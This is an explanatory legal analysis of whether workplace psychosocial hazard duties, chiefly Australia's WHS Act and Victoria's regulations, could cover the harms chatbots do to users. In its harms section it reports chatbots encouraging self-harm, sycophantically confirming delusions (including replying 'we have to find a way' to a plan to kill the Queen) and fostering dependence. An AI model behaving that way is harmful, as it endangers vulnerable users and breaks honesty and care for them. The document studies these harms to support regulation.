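# Could workplace duties on psychosocial hazards govern the harms chatbots do to their users?

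## What a psychosocial hazard duty is, and what harms chatbot users report

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of work, or of how people are treated there, that may cause psychological harm. Examples include excessive demands, bullying and poor support. In many countries, employers must identify these hazards, assess how much harm they could do and control them, much as they must with physical hazards such as unguarded saws or paint fumes. The duty is preventive, so an employer can breach it before anyone falls ill.

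People who use chatbots have also reported psychological harm, and some have died. Some of these users had turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and others to a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. The company that offers the chatbot, its deployer, does not employ these users and usually never meets them. Whether a duty written for employers could still bind deployers depends on the details of how the duty works and on whether it can handle these harms.

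### How safety law came to cover mental health

Fifty years ago occupational health was mostly about physical and chemical dangers. Boot, LaMontagne and Madsen (2024) recall in *Fifty years of research on psychosocial working conditions and health* that studies of hazards such as white spirit and asbestos filled the first issue of their field's Scandinavian journal. The idea of a psychosocial work environment was then about a decade old. Researchers in Scandinavia and the United States had begun to study how too much or too little work affected people. This led to the job strain model, in which stress comes from high demands combined with little control. In 1974 Sweden became the first country to regulate psychosocial risks.

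The European Union set a more general duty. Its 1989 Framework Directive, which *Effort-Reward Imbalance and Job Strain* describes, made employers responsible for workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work, and its principles of prevention cover the organisation of work and social relationships. Some member states referred to psychosocial risks explicitly only later. *The Role of Occupational Health Services in Psychosocial Risk Management* traces France's duty to assess these risks to a 2001 decree and Germany's explicit wording to a 2013 amendment.

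Australia also started with general laws and added detailed rules later. Safe Work Australia, the national policy agency, produced model safety laws in 2011 for each government to enact. The federal version defines "health" as "physical and psychological health" (Australian Government, 2024). Mondaq's *Survey of state WHS regulation and reform relating to psychosocial risks* quotes Marie Boland's 2018 review of the model laws, which reported a "widespread view" that the regulations and codes neglected psychological health. Ministers settled their response to the review in May 2021, and a national model code on psychosocial hazards followed in 2022. States are still catching up. South Australia's latest code, SafeWork SA's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work Code of Practice* (2026), took effect on 19 February 2026.

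The evidence behind these laws is broad, but weaker on causation than one might expect. Boot and colleagues report convincing associations between certain working conditions and both mental disorders and heart disease. But the relative risks are usually below 2, most studies rely on workers' own reports, and many measure conditions only once. By one estimate, five conditions, including job strain and bullying, account for 26% of depression cases among working Europeans, if the associations are causal. Legislators acted anyway, and Sweden did so before most of the research existed. Anyone who thinks chatbot harms are too poorly understood for a similar duty has to explain why legislators should now require stronger evidence. One possible answer is that workplace researchers have since built up decades of cohort studies, whereas chatbot researchers have mostly case reports and simulations.

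### Typical hazards and the risk-management cycle

The Australian Government's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work Code of Practice 2024* lists 17 common hazards. Some concern the job and its setting: heavy demands, fatigue, low control, insecurity, unclear roles, isolation, intrusive surveillance, traumatic events or material, and a bad physical environment. Others are management failures: poor support, badly handled change, unfair decisions and too little recognition. The rest are behaviours: violence, bullying, harassment and conflict. The list is not exhaustive, and according to the code, hazards often cause harm in combination.

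For example, a call-centre worker's software may put through the next caller as soon as the last one hangs up. Many callers are angry, and nobody is there to take over on the evening shift. The unbroken queue is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be.

In Australia and New Zealand, the duty to deal with psychosocial hazards falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), a broader term than "employer" that also includes, for example, non-profit bodies. The PCBU works through a four-step cycle.

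The employer starts by identifying the hazards it could reasonably foresee. It must consult the workers, and under the code it also looks at complaints, sick leave, turnover and hours worked, because some hazards never produce an incident report. In the call centre, watching the evening shift for a week might be enough to find the hazards.

Next the PCBU assesses the risks. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Managing psychosocial risks at work* gives the example of high workload, where the assessor considers how long the workload stays high, how often this happens and how excessive it is. The assessor also considers how many workers it affects, how much care they would need to recover and whether anyone could die. Hazards have to be assessed together, because an angry caller does more harm to a worker who is alone and cannot slow the queue. A PCBU that already knows the risks and how to control them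 may skip this step.

The call centre must then eliminate the risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise minimise them. It could program a pause between calls, let staff hang up on abusive callers and put a second person on the evening shift. The code favours changes like these to the design of work over training individuals to cope. This preference follows the hierarchy of controls, which is to remove the hazard if possible, then reduce it by design, and leave instructions and warnings until last because they depend on people remembering and obeying them. Laws vary in how strictly they impose that order on psychosocial hazards, and Victoria has written its own version.

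Finally, the PCBU reviews its controls and, if they fall short, repeats the process. It must review them when a control is failing, when a new hazard appears, and before any change likely to create a risk that existing controls may not handle. In its guidance on AI at work, Safe Work Australia gives a software update as an example of such a change.

Most of this would apply easily to a deployer, which can search complaints and usage records for hazards and test updates before release. Consultation would be harder. Workers can elect health and safety representatives who can demand a review, but a chatbot's users have no equivalent representatives.

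### What "reasonably practicable" means

The duty does not demand perfect safety. It demands what a PCBU can reasonably do, or could reasonably have done at the time in question, once it has weighed all the relevant matters. Section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act names five of them:

1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
2. how much harm might result;
3. what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the hazard or risk and about ways to eliminate or minimise it;
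4. whether suitable ways to do so are available;
5. after all that, the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Cost is deliberately the last factor considered, so a business may not decide what protection to provide by starting from its budget. The test is objective, so a struggling company owes the same protection as a rich one facing the same hazard. Under the Australian Government's code, a plan to offer a service at a particular price also cannot override the duty.

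The words "ought reasonably to know" stop a company from protecting itself by not looking for risks. This may be the most useful part of the definition for chatbots, since often only the deployer can see patterns across millions of conversations. However, under the code, eliminating a risk may not be reasonably practicable if doing so would prevent the business from delivering the service at all.

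### The harms chatbot users report

Much of what is known about these harms comes from news reports, lawsuits and users' own accounts. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They chose equal numbers by design, so the counts don't show how common each harm is. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, treat the best-known cases as "sentinel events", which reveal plausible ways a chatbot could do serious harm but don't establish that chatbots generally cause it. Four kinds of harm matter here, and they overlap in practice.

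**Encouragement of self-harm** occurs when a chatbot's replies validate, normalise or assist a user's wish to hurt themselves. Fraser and colleagues cite the deaths of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, and of Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared products using 960 conversations in which one language model played people in suicidal crisis and another marked the chatbots' replies. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation, against 5.0 for general chatbots. However, xAI's general chatbot Grok 4.3 was in the worst group with the companion apps, and even the two safest products, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. Six experts checked the definitions in the marking scheme,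 but because the users were simulated, the study measured a hazard rather than injuries.

The nearest workplace equivalents are bullying, where the harm also comes through words, and poor support, which under the code includes an inadequate response when someone raises a problem. One difference is that chatbot users are often already in crisis when they start a conversation. Safety law makes some provision for this, since under the code businesses should identify workers at greater risk and consider whether they need further controls.

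**Reinforced delusions** occur when a chatbot's replies confirm and strengthen a false belief. A likely contributor is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe chatbots that told people with managed schizophrenia that their diagnoses were wrong. They also describe a man who discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a companion chatbot over thousands of messages. The chatbot once replied, "we have to find a way".

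None of the 17 workplace hazards closely resembles a chatbot agreeing with a user's delusion. Most of them harm people through pressure, conflict or neglect, whereas agreement is pleasant. Isolation comes closest, because an isolated person has fewer people to question a strange idea. The hazard's absence from the list is not a legal obstacle when the list is open-ended, and the usual assessment questions about duration, frequency and severity fit well, since a delusion can build up over weeks. Spotting the hazard would be harder, because a user who feels understood has no reason to complain. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a central platform, modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for reporting drug side effects, where users, teachers and therapists could flag new cases.

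**Emotional dependence** is reliance on a chatbot that displaces human relationships or that the user finds hard to stop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit groups by main theme. That theme was addiction, dependence and the displacement of relationships in 176 posts, and relapse and recovery in another 153. One of the groups is r/ChatbotAddiction, so the posts show what dependence is like for people who have it but provide little evidence about everyone else. Fraser and colleagues say that companion chatbots often complement human relationships instead of replacing them.

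Like overwork, dependence is partly a matter of how much exposure a person has. But unlike an overworked call-centre worker, who wants the calls to stop, a dependent user wants more conversation. The attachment may also be what the company is selling. A deployer could argue that eliminating the risk would eliminate the service, and the code does not rule this out. Even then, the deployer would have to minimise the risk, for example by removing features that pressure users to stay.

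**Distress when a companion changes or disappears.** An update, a new restriction or a closure can leave users grieving for something they experienced as a relationship. This harm has the least evidence of the four. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues mention users upset when companions began to behave differently. In one of their cases, a 35-year-old man's delusional grief after a service changed turned into aggression towards his family and the police.

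This harm has the closest match at work. The code lists poor organisational change management as a hazard, and describes it as change without enough consultation, information or support. But a deployer that makes a companion less intimate as a safety measure, to reduce dependence, may distress the users it means to protect. Under the code, a business should test that its controls do not introduce new risks, so a deployer could not assume that such a restriction is safe.

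### Has anyone proposed this?

Searches of the web and of research preprints found no proposal to apply psychosocial hazard duties to the harms chatbots do to their users, though one could exist in a law journal or a submission to an inquiry. Several writers have come close to proposing this.

The nearest precedent concerns social media. From 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former British civil servant, argued for a statutory duty on platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. Woods and Perrin (2019) drew openly on health and safety legislation in *Internet Harm Reduction*. In *A proposal for harm reduction in social media*, Woods (2018) reasoned that the ordinary law of negligence seemed insufficient, partly because of how courts treat non-physical injury. That reason applies just as well to chatbots. Carnegie UK Trust then extended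 the idea to AI in its *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which recommended such a duty as a "good starting point" for any technology that affects its end users. This comes very close to applying workplace duties to chatbots, but it borrows the general duty without the psychosocial rules.

The same submission reprints a 2018 answer in which the British government said that the Health and Safety at Work Act already covers AI software. But the relevant section applies to articles "for use at work", and a companion app on a teenager's phone is not one. Writing on AI as a psychosocial hazard also tends to be limited to work. Safe Work Australia's guidance is about workers, and so is *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a paper for the International Labour Organization.

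Fraser and colleagues propose a general, open-ended duty of care for companion chatbot providers because these companies hold power over users' emotional lives. Australia's new digital duty of care, whose draft took its central test from workplace law, is the closest any legislature has come to such a duty.

### Five questions for every case

A duty can sound the same in two statutes and work quite differently, so each of the cases that follow faces the same questions.

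1. Who owes the duty, and to whom? A deployer may not have built the model it offers, and its users are not its workers. Australian safety law has a category of "other persons" whom a business's work may put at risk, and users would have to fit there.
2. What counts as a hazard? A law may cover any source of psychological harm, or only named ones such as suicide content.
3. Which controls must come first? Some laws demand changes to design, while others accept a warning on the screen.
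4. What must the enforcer prove? It could be an injury and its cause, or only that the company failed to take a precaution that was reasonably practicable.
5. Who enforces the duty? It may be an inspector who can act before anyone suffers harm, a regulator with fines, or a bereaved family with a lawyer.

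## The Australian Work Health and Safety Act: does it already protect a chatbot's users?

The case for a new safety duty on chatbot companies depends partly on whether Australia already has one. Its model Work Health and Safety Act protects many people besides workers, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that some chatbot users are among them. The argument is weaker the further the user is from any workplace, and apparently no court has heard it.

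### The duty to people who are not workers

Section 19(1) of the Act requires a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU) to ensure the health and safety of its workers while they are at work. In Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025), section 19(2) protects "other persons" from risks that come from "work carried out" in running the business. Both duties extend only to what is reasonably practicable. The second usually protects visitors, customers and pedestrians walking past a building site.

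Nothing in section 19(2) requires the other person to be on the business's premises or to have bought anything from it. The Act's definition of health, which includes psychological health, applies to both duties. Read literally, then, a business must take reasonably practicable steps to stop its work from endangering a stranger's mental health. That is most of what a duty on chatbot companies would need. (Victoria has kept its own statute instead of enacting the model Act.)

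The regulations on psychosocial hazards are more closely tied to work. Regulation 55A of the Commonwealth regulations (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) limits these hazards to four sources: the design or management of work, a work environment, equipment at a workplace, and workplace interactions or behaviours. Regulation 55B defines a psychosocial risk as a risk to "a worker or other person" arising from such a hazard. So the hazard must come from work, but it can put anyone at risk. For example, understaffing at a crisis line is a workplace hazard that may hurt callers as well as counsellors.

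Comcare, the federal safety regulator, takes the same view, and its *Regulatory guide* connects the regulations to both duties in section 19. The Northern Territory's regulator, NT WorkSafe, describes the regulations more narrowly. In its *2023 Psychosocial Regulations*, the other person is someone "at a workplace", which would exclude a user at home.

Section 19(2) could therefore cover a chatbot user even if the regulations do not. The company would owe that user the general duty, including the duty to eliminate or minimise risks, but the detailed psychosocial rules on what this involves would not apply.

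### What courts have decided about non-workers

On 21 April 2022 a truck driver named Darren Spinks parked at a container depot in Sydney and began to walk away from his truck. A reach stacker, a large vehicle that lifts shipping containers, reversed into him and killed him. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, prosecuted the depot's operator, arguing that Spinks was the company's "worker" or, failing that, an "other person".

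The District Court found the company guilty in April 2026. According to LEAP Legal Software's *SafeWork NSW v ANJ Container Services & Bond Stores Pty Ltd*, a machine-written summary of the judgment, the company had not properly assessed the danger of reversing vehicles or enforced a traffic plan that kept pedestrians away from them. The summary suggests that the court relied on the duty to workers, but Safety Solutions' *$800K fine after pedestrian fatally struck by reversing reach stacker* (2026) reports a conviction under section 19(2). The Safety Solutions article is more likely to be right because it covers the final outcome. It does not name the company, but the date and facts match. The company may appeal.

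SafeWork NSW had a good reason to charge both duties. In *SafeWork NSW v Tattam Express* (2025), a forklift injured a truck driver employed by another firm while he was delivering goods to Tattam's site. Master Builders Queensland's *WHS decision reinforces the importance of effective contractor management* explains that the regulator relied on the duty to workers. According to Hamilton Locke's *Not my monkey, not my circus*, the prosecution ended because the court decided that the driver was not Tattam's worker. A prosecutor could face the same difficulty with a chatbot user who works for someone else.

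The depot case shows that section 19(2) is enforced, but it involved a reversing vehicle, which has little in common with a chatbot. The case of LiveBetter, a care provider, is closer because the danger came from the service itself and the victim was the person receiving it. A woman with a disability died of burns after she was placed in a bath that was far too hot. In May 2026 the District Court fined LiveBetter A$675,000 under section 19(2) (SafeWork NSW, 2026).

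Neither case settles whether the duty still applies once someone is at home. The most useful ruling on that question, from 2018, concerned Wagga Motors, a repair business that fixed an oil leak in a horse truck's hydraulic tailgate and returned the truck without testing the tailgate. Several days later, at a horse stud, the tailgate apparently fell on a worker and killed him. The repairer argued that section 19(2) could not apply because the truck had by then left its premises and its control.

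The judge disagreed. As LEAP Legal Software's *Safe Work NSW v Wagga Motors Pty Ltd* summarises the ruling, the words "from work carried out" describe where the risk comes from and do not confine the duty to the place or time of the work. The duty still covers only people who are close enough to the risk.

This ruling helps chatbot users considerably, but it was a preliminary ruling by a trial court. The judge held back his orders so the parties could consider taking the question to a higher court. The man who died was at work, though for a different business, so a later judge could decide that a person in a private home is in a different position.

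### Four users

The Act applies very differently to the same software depending on who is using it and why. Suppose an accounting firm tells a new graduate to take her questions to a chatbot instead of a supervisor. She becomes isolated and starts to believe that her colleagues are plotting against her, and the chatbot agrees. Her employer clearly owes her the duty in section 19(1), and the psychosocial regulations apply too, because the hazard comes from how the firm designed her job. The argument would be harder to make if she continued the conversation at home that night about her private life, because the employer's duty covers her only while she is at work. The company behind the chatbot is not her employer, so it could owe her only the duty to other persons or the separate duties of designers and suppliers.

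The second user, a patient, has the strongest case of the three users who are not workers. A clinic gives people waiting for therapy a chatbot in place of a weekly call from a nurse. The patient is an "other person", much like LiveBetter's client, and replacing the call is a decision about the design of the clinic's work. So both section 19(2) and the regulations plausibly apply, and under the reasoning in *Wagga Motors* it should not matter that the patient uses the chatbot at home. The clinic could not pass its duty on to the software company. Under the Act, two businesses can owe the same duty, each to the extent that it can influence and control the matter. The clinic can decide which patients get the chatbot and have a nurse read worrying conversations, while perhaps only the software company can retrain the model.

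A customer who asks a shop's support bot about a refund is also an "other person", and the bot does a job that the shop's staff used to do. The law applies here but requires little, because most questions about refunds carry almost no risk of psychological injury. The shop might satisfy the duty by limiting the bot to shop business and passing distressed customers to a person. The risk would be higher if the bot were a general-purpose model under the shop's brand that could discuss anything at any hour.

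The last user is alone at home with a companion app. The deployer supplies the app directly, without an employer, clinic or shop in between, and the psychosocial regulations probably don't apply. A home is not a workplace unless somebody works there, and a chat with a companion is not a workplace interaction. Designing a product is also different from designing work. If a manager skipped a safety review to meet a launch date, a court would probably resist the argument that the resulting hazard "relates to" bad management of work. That reading would make nearly every defective product that could distress a buyer a psychosocial hazard.

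That leaves the home user with section 19(2) alone, and several obstacles to get past.

### Is a chatbot's reply "work carried out"?

The Act defines "worker" and "workplace" but not "work", so a deployer could argue that a reply generated with no employee involved does not count as work.

One response is that a chatbot's reply is the company's own work, done by a machine. This argument fits a support bot that has replaced staff reasonably well. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* similarly interprets a new state law on AI at work as treating digital systems as a "system of work". The argument fits a companion app less well, because the conversation is the product and the company may never have employed anyone to provide it.

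A better response is to focus on what people at the company did rather than on the companion's reply. They wrote its instructions, chose how to test it and released it. All of that is plainly work, and under *Wagga Motors* work can create a risk that appears later and somewhere else. Just as the repairer in that case failed to test a tailgate, a deployer might fail to test how its companion responds to a suicidal user.

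New Zealand's regulator has used safety law to prosecute a company whose product is words. Scoop describes the case against SBS, a health and safety consultancy charged with failing in its duty to a client's workers. A court refused to dismiss the charge and SBS pleaded guilty, then appealed on the ground that the law did not apply to it. Whatever the merits of the appeal, the prosecution shows that a regulator is willing to bring such a case.

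This argument is too broad. If designing a product counts as work, and the risk may appear anywhere, section 19(2) might also apply to novels, poker machines and dating apps. A judge could limit the duty by relying on the Act's main object, which is to secure the health and safety of "workers and workplaces". The best reply to this objection is probably the limit in *Wagga Motors*, closeness to the risk. A companion app's user is closer than a novel's reader, because the company's system responds to that particular person and may keep a record of what they said. It is unclear whether a court would draw the line there.

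Even if the duty applies, a prosecutor has to prove a breach and, for the offence in the depot case, that the breach exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness. According to LEAP Legal Software's summary of *Wagga Motors*, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's failure was a significant or substantial cause of the exposure. This is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a suicide. But many users are at risk before they open the app, and the deployer would say that it didn't create that risk. The prosecutor would need evidence that a particular failure, such as replies that encouraged self-harm, made the danger worse.

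A lesser offence requires only the breach. In May 2026 a court fined Ausino Group A$20,000 for it after wind blew a mobile scaffold six storeys down onto a neighbour's glass roof. SafeWork NSW's notice of the case mentions no injury. Under the model Act, the maximum fine for a company, before adjustment for inflation, is A$700,000 for the lesser offence and A$2.09 million for the offence in the depot case, both small sums for a large AI company.

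### Is software "plant"?

Sections 22 to 26 of the Act also impose duties on businesses that design, manufacture, import, supply or install "plant", the Act's term for machinery and equipment. Lawyers call these upstream duties because they fall on companies that handle the plant before workers use it. Designers must make their plant safe so far as is reasonably practicable, carry out any necessary tests and tell buyers the results. Regulators do enforce these duties. In December 2025, for example, a court fined Allcott Hire A$90,000 for supplying unsafe plant, according to SafeWork NSW (2025).

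The definition of plant includes any "machinery, equipment, appliance, container, implement and tool", along with components and anything connected to them. Software is a tool in ordinary speech, and arguably a component of the computer that runs it. In its guidance on AI, Safe Work Australia tells designers of "AI and digital technologies" that they have duties under the model laws. Those duties apply only to plant, substances and structures, and software is hardly a substance or a structure, so the agency evidently considers it plant. But the agency makes policy and does not enforce the law, and its view would not bind a court.

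Even if this argument succeeded, it would protect fewer users than one might expect. The plant must be something that people use at a workplace, or could reasonably be expected to use there. A general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies, but a companion app probably doesn't. Even then, the designer's duty protects only people who use or handle the plant at a workplace, and others nearby whom it may affect. The graduate at the accounting firm would be protected at her desk but not when she opened the same program at home. The *Model WHS Explanatory Memo*, which accompanied the original bill, describes the purpose of these duties as ensuring the "integrity of products used for work".

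Suppliers could also avoid the duty because, under section 6 of the Act, a supply occurs when possession passes to the customer. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a website never possesses the model, which stays on the company's servers. A downloaded app might count, but it usually just connects to a model running elsewhere. The importer's duty has a similar problem, because importing means bringing a thing into the jurisdiction from outside Australia. The designer's duty doesn't depend on possession, and the Act counts modifying a design as designing. So a company that redesigned a chatbot for use in clinics could owe this duty, as long as software counts as plant.

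### Companies outside Australia

Many of the best-known chatbot companies are American. The model Act leaves each parliament to write section 11, which covers how the Act applies outside the jurisdiction, so whether the law reaches these companies could differ between New South Wales and the Northern Territory. A prosecutor would stress that the user, the conversation and the harm were all in Australia, while the company would reply that it did all of its work in California.

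An Australian subsidiary might be easier to pursue, but perhaps to little effect. Businesses that share a duty must each do what they have the capacity to influence and control, and a local sales office may have no say over how the model behaves. The clinic's patient and the shop's customer mostly avoid this problem because an Australian business chose to deploy the chatbot, but there is often no such business when someone uses a foreign companion app at home.

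### Britain and the United States

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 might suit a chatbot user better than the Australian text. It requires every employer, so far as is reasonably practicable, to conduct its undertaking in a way that does not expose "persons not in his employment who may be affected thereby" to risks to their health or safety. Offering a companion app is clearly part of conducting the undertaking, so nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as work.

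British courts have also read the word "risk" broadly. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over cooling towers containing bacteria that could cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone in the street had breathed in the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was enough. The Australian court in *Wagga Motors* referred to this decision. In Britain, however, the defendant has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in Australia the prosecution has to prove that it could.

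The British Act is less explicit about mental health than the Australian one, though. It doesn't define "health", but a prosecutor could rely on its definition of personal injury, which includes impairment of a person's mental condition.

The general duty clause in America's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is much narrower. It requires an employer to provide its own employees with a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause them "death or serious physical harm". The patient, the customer and the companion user aren't employees, so the clause doesn't protect them. Even the graduate would struggle to rely on it unless the hazard threatened her life or body as well as her mind. Many large chatbot companies have their head offices in the United States, where an argument that works under Australian or British law could fail.

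### New South Wales's Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales has gone further than other states on AI at work. Its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which covers any chatbot and perhaps a spreadsheet. An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, was wider still because it also listed software, according to Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*.

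The Act does three main things, as described in SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*:

- It makes clear that a business's existing duty to its workers includes protecting them from risks that come from its use of digital work systems.
- It creates a new duty, in section 21A, to protect workers when such a system allocates their work.
- It lets union officials with entry permits require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a system relevant to a suspected breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

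NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, as passed by the lower house, lists the risks that an employer must consider under section 21A: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. These are the risks of a rostering program or a delivery app. The list doesn't include a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but the general duty would cover that risk if an employee had to use the chatbot.

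Most of the Act was not yet in force by the middle of 2026, and SafeWork NSW had announced no start date for the rest. The first provisions to commence let the regulator write guidelines on the inspection power, and the others cannot start until at least a month after it publishes them. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out plans for two rounds of targeted consultation followed by a public one.

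The inspection power has worried employers and their advisers. Greenwood's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026), written for the employer group Business NSW, treats the wider rights of union officials as one of the law's main changes. The law firm Lander & Rogers warns of "significant practical, timing and financial challenges", partly because a business may use the same system in places with different privacy laws. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* reports that opposition parties won changes to the timing and to some of the rights and obligations before the bill passed. SafeWork NSW answers that permit holders could already inspect digital systems, and that only the right to demand help is new.

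That help may be less useful for a chatbot than for a rostering program. An employer can show an inspector its own settings and instructions, but it usually can't give access to the inner workings of a model that belongs to someone else. Holding Redlich, another law firm, expects businesses to rely on the suppliers of their systems for help assessing risks.

The Act might even weaken protection for people who aren't workers. Its new duties mention only workers, though the section it amends also protects other persons. A deployer's lawyer would argue that parliament considered AI in 2026 and chose to protect workers alone. The argument isn't strong, because SafeWork NSW describes the change to the primary duty as a clarification of what businesses already owed their workers, and nothing in the new wording removes the protection in section 19(2).

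### Would a safety regulator act?

Safe Work Australia's guidance suggests that regulators see AI mainly as a danger to workers. Its four-page fact sheet, *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (July 2026), covers changes such as automated tasks, workplace monitoring and wearable devices. Its only mention of chatbots presents the user as a possible source of trouble for the worker, who may be responsible for decisions by a system they can't control, where "another user can influence outputs".

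The fact sheet likewise lists flawed digital systems that may frustrate customers and patients as a hazard because frustrated people may then mistreat staff. The clearest exception is a remark that flawed patient care plans created by digital technology may harm "others at the workplace". That supports the view that the Act protects the clinic's patient, at least on the premises. Safe Work Australia does not present the list as complete, and its main AI guidance also recognises the duty to other people affected by the work. Still, an inspector who relied on the fact sheet would have little reason to investigate a companion app.

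The prosecution record supports this. SafeWork NSW lists 19 cases from February to June 2026, all concerning physical dangers such as falls, forklifts and electricity. Only two of them, LiveBetter and Ausino, rest on section 19(2). There have been prosecutions over psychological harm in Australia, but the victims in the leading cases were workers.

A regulator might not hear about a death linked to a chatbot. Businesses must notify the regulator of certain suicides. For workers, the December 2025 model text covers many circumstances, including exposure to severe psychosocial hazards. For anyone else, the suicide must happen at a workplace, such as a bridge or a tall building, where suicide is a foreseeable risk and a physical hazard could be used. A family could argue that a user's suicide at home fell under the separate rule on deaths arising from the conduct of a business, but a company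 that disagreed would not report it.

The regulator's capacity is growing a little. According to Holding Redlich, SafeWork NSW has committed to about 20 specialist psychosocial inspectors, who will also look at digital systems. The firm expects the regulator to begin with education and perhaps improvement notices. Improvement notices would suit chatbot hazards well, since inspectors can issue them before anyone is harmed. But the same inspectors will also have to deal with bullying and overwork across the state.

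They could also reasonably say that chatbots are someone else's responsibility. Australia now has an online safety duty with its own regulator, and the federal government has promised AI legislation with a dedicated AI regulator, according to ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The latest national review of safety law, released in October 2026, seems unlikely to change priorities. It calls for a national strategy on AI, but the risks described in ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) are surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and loss of control over one's job.

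Under the model Act, only the regulator and its authorised inspectors can prosecute, so the user's family could not do so if the regulator did nothing. The ACTU, Australia's main union federation, wants unions to be able to step in when a regulator is "unable or unwilling to prosecute". That might help the graduate at the accounting firm, but the person with the companion app has no union.

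## Victoria's psychological health regulations: which controls must come first

The Victorian Government's *Occupational Health and Safety (Psychological Health) Regulations 2025* limit how far employers may rely on training people to cope with a bad situation instead of improving it. They are a useful model for chatbots because an on-screen warning, like training, leaves the product unchanged and depends on the user to act. However, the regulations do not cover chatbot users. Their purpose is to protect employees, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *New regulations make psychological health a priority* (2025).

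Victorian employers already had a general duty to protect mental health, but psychological injuries were becoming more expensive. WorkSafe Victoria's *Occupational Health and Safety (Psychological Health) Regulations Amendment 2022 Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022), which the consultancy Deloitte prepared, put the average cost of a claim at about A$220,000 in 2021. The average claim lasted 37.5 weeks in 2020, more than twice as long as claims for other injuries. Some employers did not know that the duty covered mental health, and others did not know how to control the risks.

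The new regulations took effect on 1 December 2025 and are separate from the state's general safety regulations, as the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *VPS employer guide* (2025) explains. WorkSafe Victoria, the state regulator, wrote a compliance code for them. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *How to use this compliance code*, an employer who follows the code automatically complies with the duties it covers. An employer may comply in another way, but Lander & Rogers warns that prosecutors can use a failure to follow the code as evidence.

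### The order of controls

Regulation 15 contains the order, and WorkSafe Victoria's *Control risks*, the relevant part of the code, goes through it clause by clause:

1. The employer must eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable.
2. Otherwise it must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can alter the management of work, plant, systems of work, work design or the workplace environment. It can also use information, instruction or training, alone or alongside those changes.
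3. It may use information, instruction or training alone only if none of those changes is reasonably practicable.
4. If it uses training alongside other changes, training must not be the "predominant" control.

In the second step, the employer has to start with whichever of the five kinds of change are most effective. The regulations do not rank them, and the most effective ones will differ between workplaces. The test of what is reasonably practicable is close to the one in the model Act, although Victoria's list includes cost but not whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

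The meaning of "predominant" could be disputed, because an employer might get different answers by counting its measures, comparing what it spent on each or estimating how much each one reduces the risk. In the code's example, an employer worried about violent customers installs protective screens and duress alarms as its main control, then trains staff to use the alarms and calm people down. Risk reduction seems the most sensible test, since an employer could otherwise satisfy the rule by buying an expensive control that doesn't work.

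The code's examples of changes to plant include software that recognises and classifies distressing images. WorkSafe Victoria therefore seems to share Safe Work Australia's view that software can be plant.

### A worked example: staff who watch crash footage

Suppose an insurer in Melbourne employs twelve people to settle claims after serious road crashes. They watch dashcam footage, some of which shows people dying. Exposure to traumatic events or content is one of 16 hazards in WorkSafe Victoria's *Appendix C*, which notes that the effects of repeated exposure can build up.

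The insurer should first ask whether anyone needs to watch the footage. In many claims nobody disputes who was at fault, so staff can settle them without opening the video, which eliminates the risk from those recordings. The insurer can't do the same for disputed claims if the footage is the only good evidence, and the code allows for jobs where an employer can't remove the exposure.

For the disputed claims, the insurer has to change how the work is done. Software could find the part of the recording that matters, so that a reviewer watches 20 seconds instead of ten minutes. Reviewers could see small black-and-white images and keep the sound off. The insurer could flag the worst files so that nobody opens one by accident, and schedule them early in the shift so that people have time to recover before they go home. It could also limit how many fatal crashes each person reviews in a week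 and hire enough staff to make the limit realistic. The code also counts a heavy caseload of traumatic material as high job demands, so the limit would reduce both hazards.

Rotating the task would also reduce each reviewer's exposure, but it would expose more people to the footage. The code requires employers to consider whether a control creates new risks. Here, that might depend on whether twelve people with a little exposure are better off than four with a lot.

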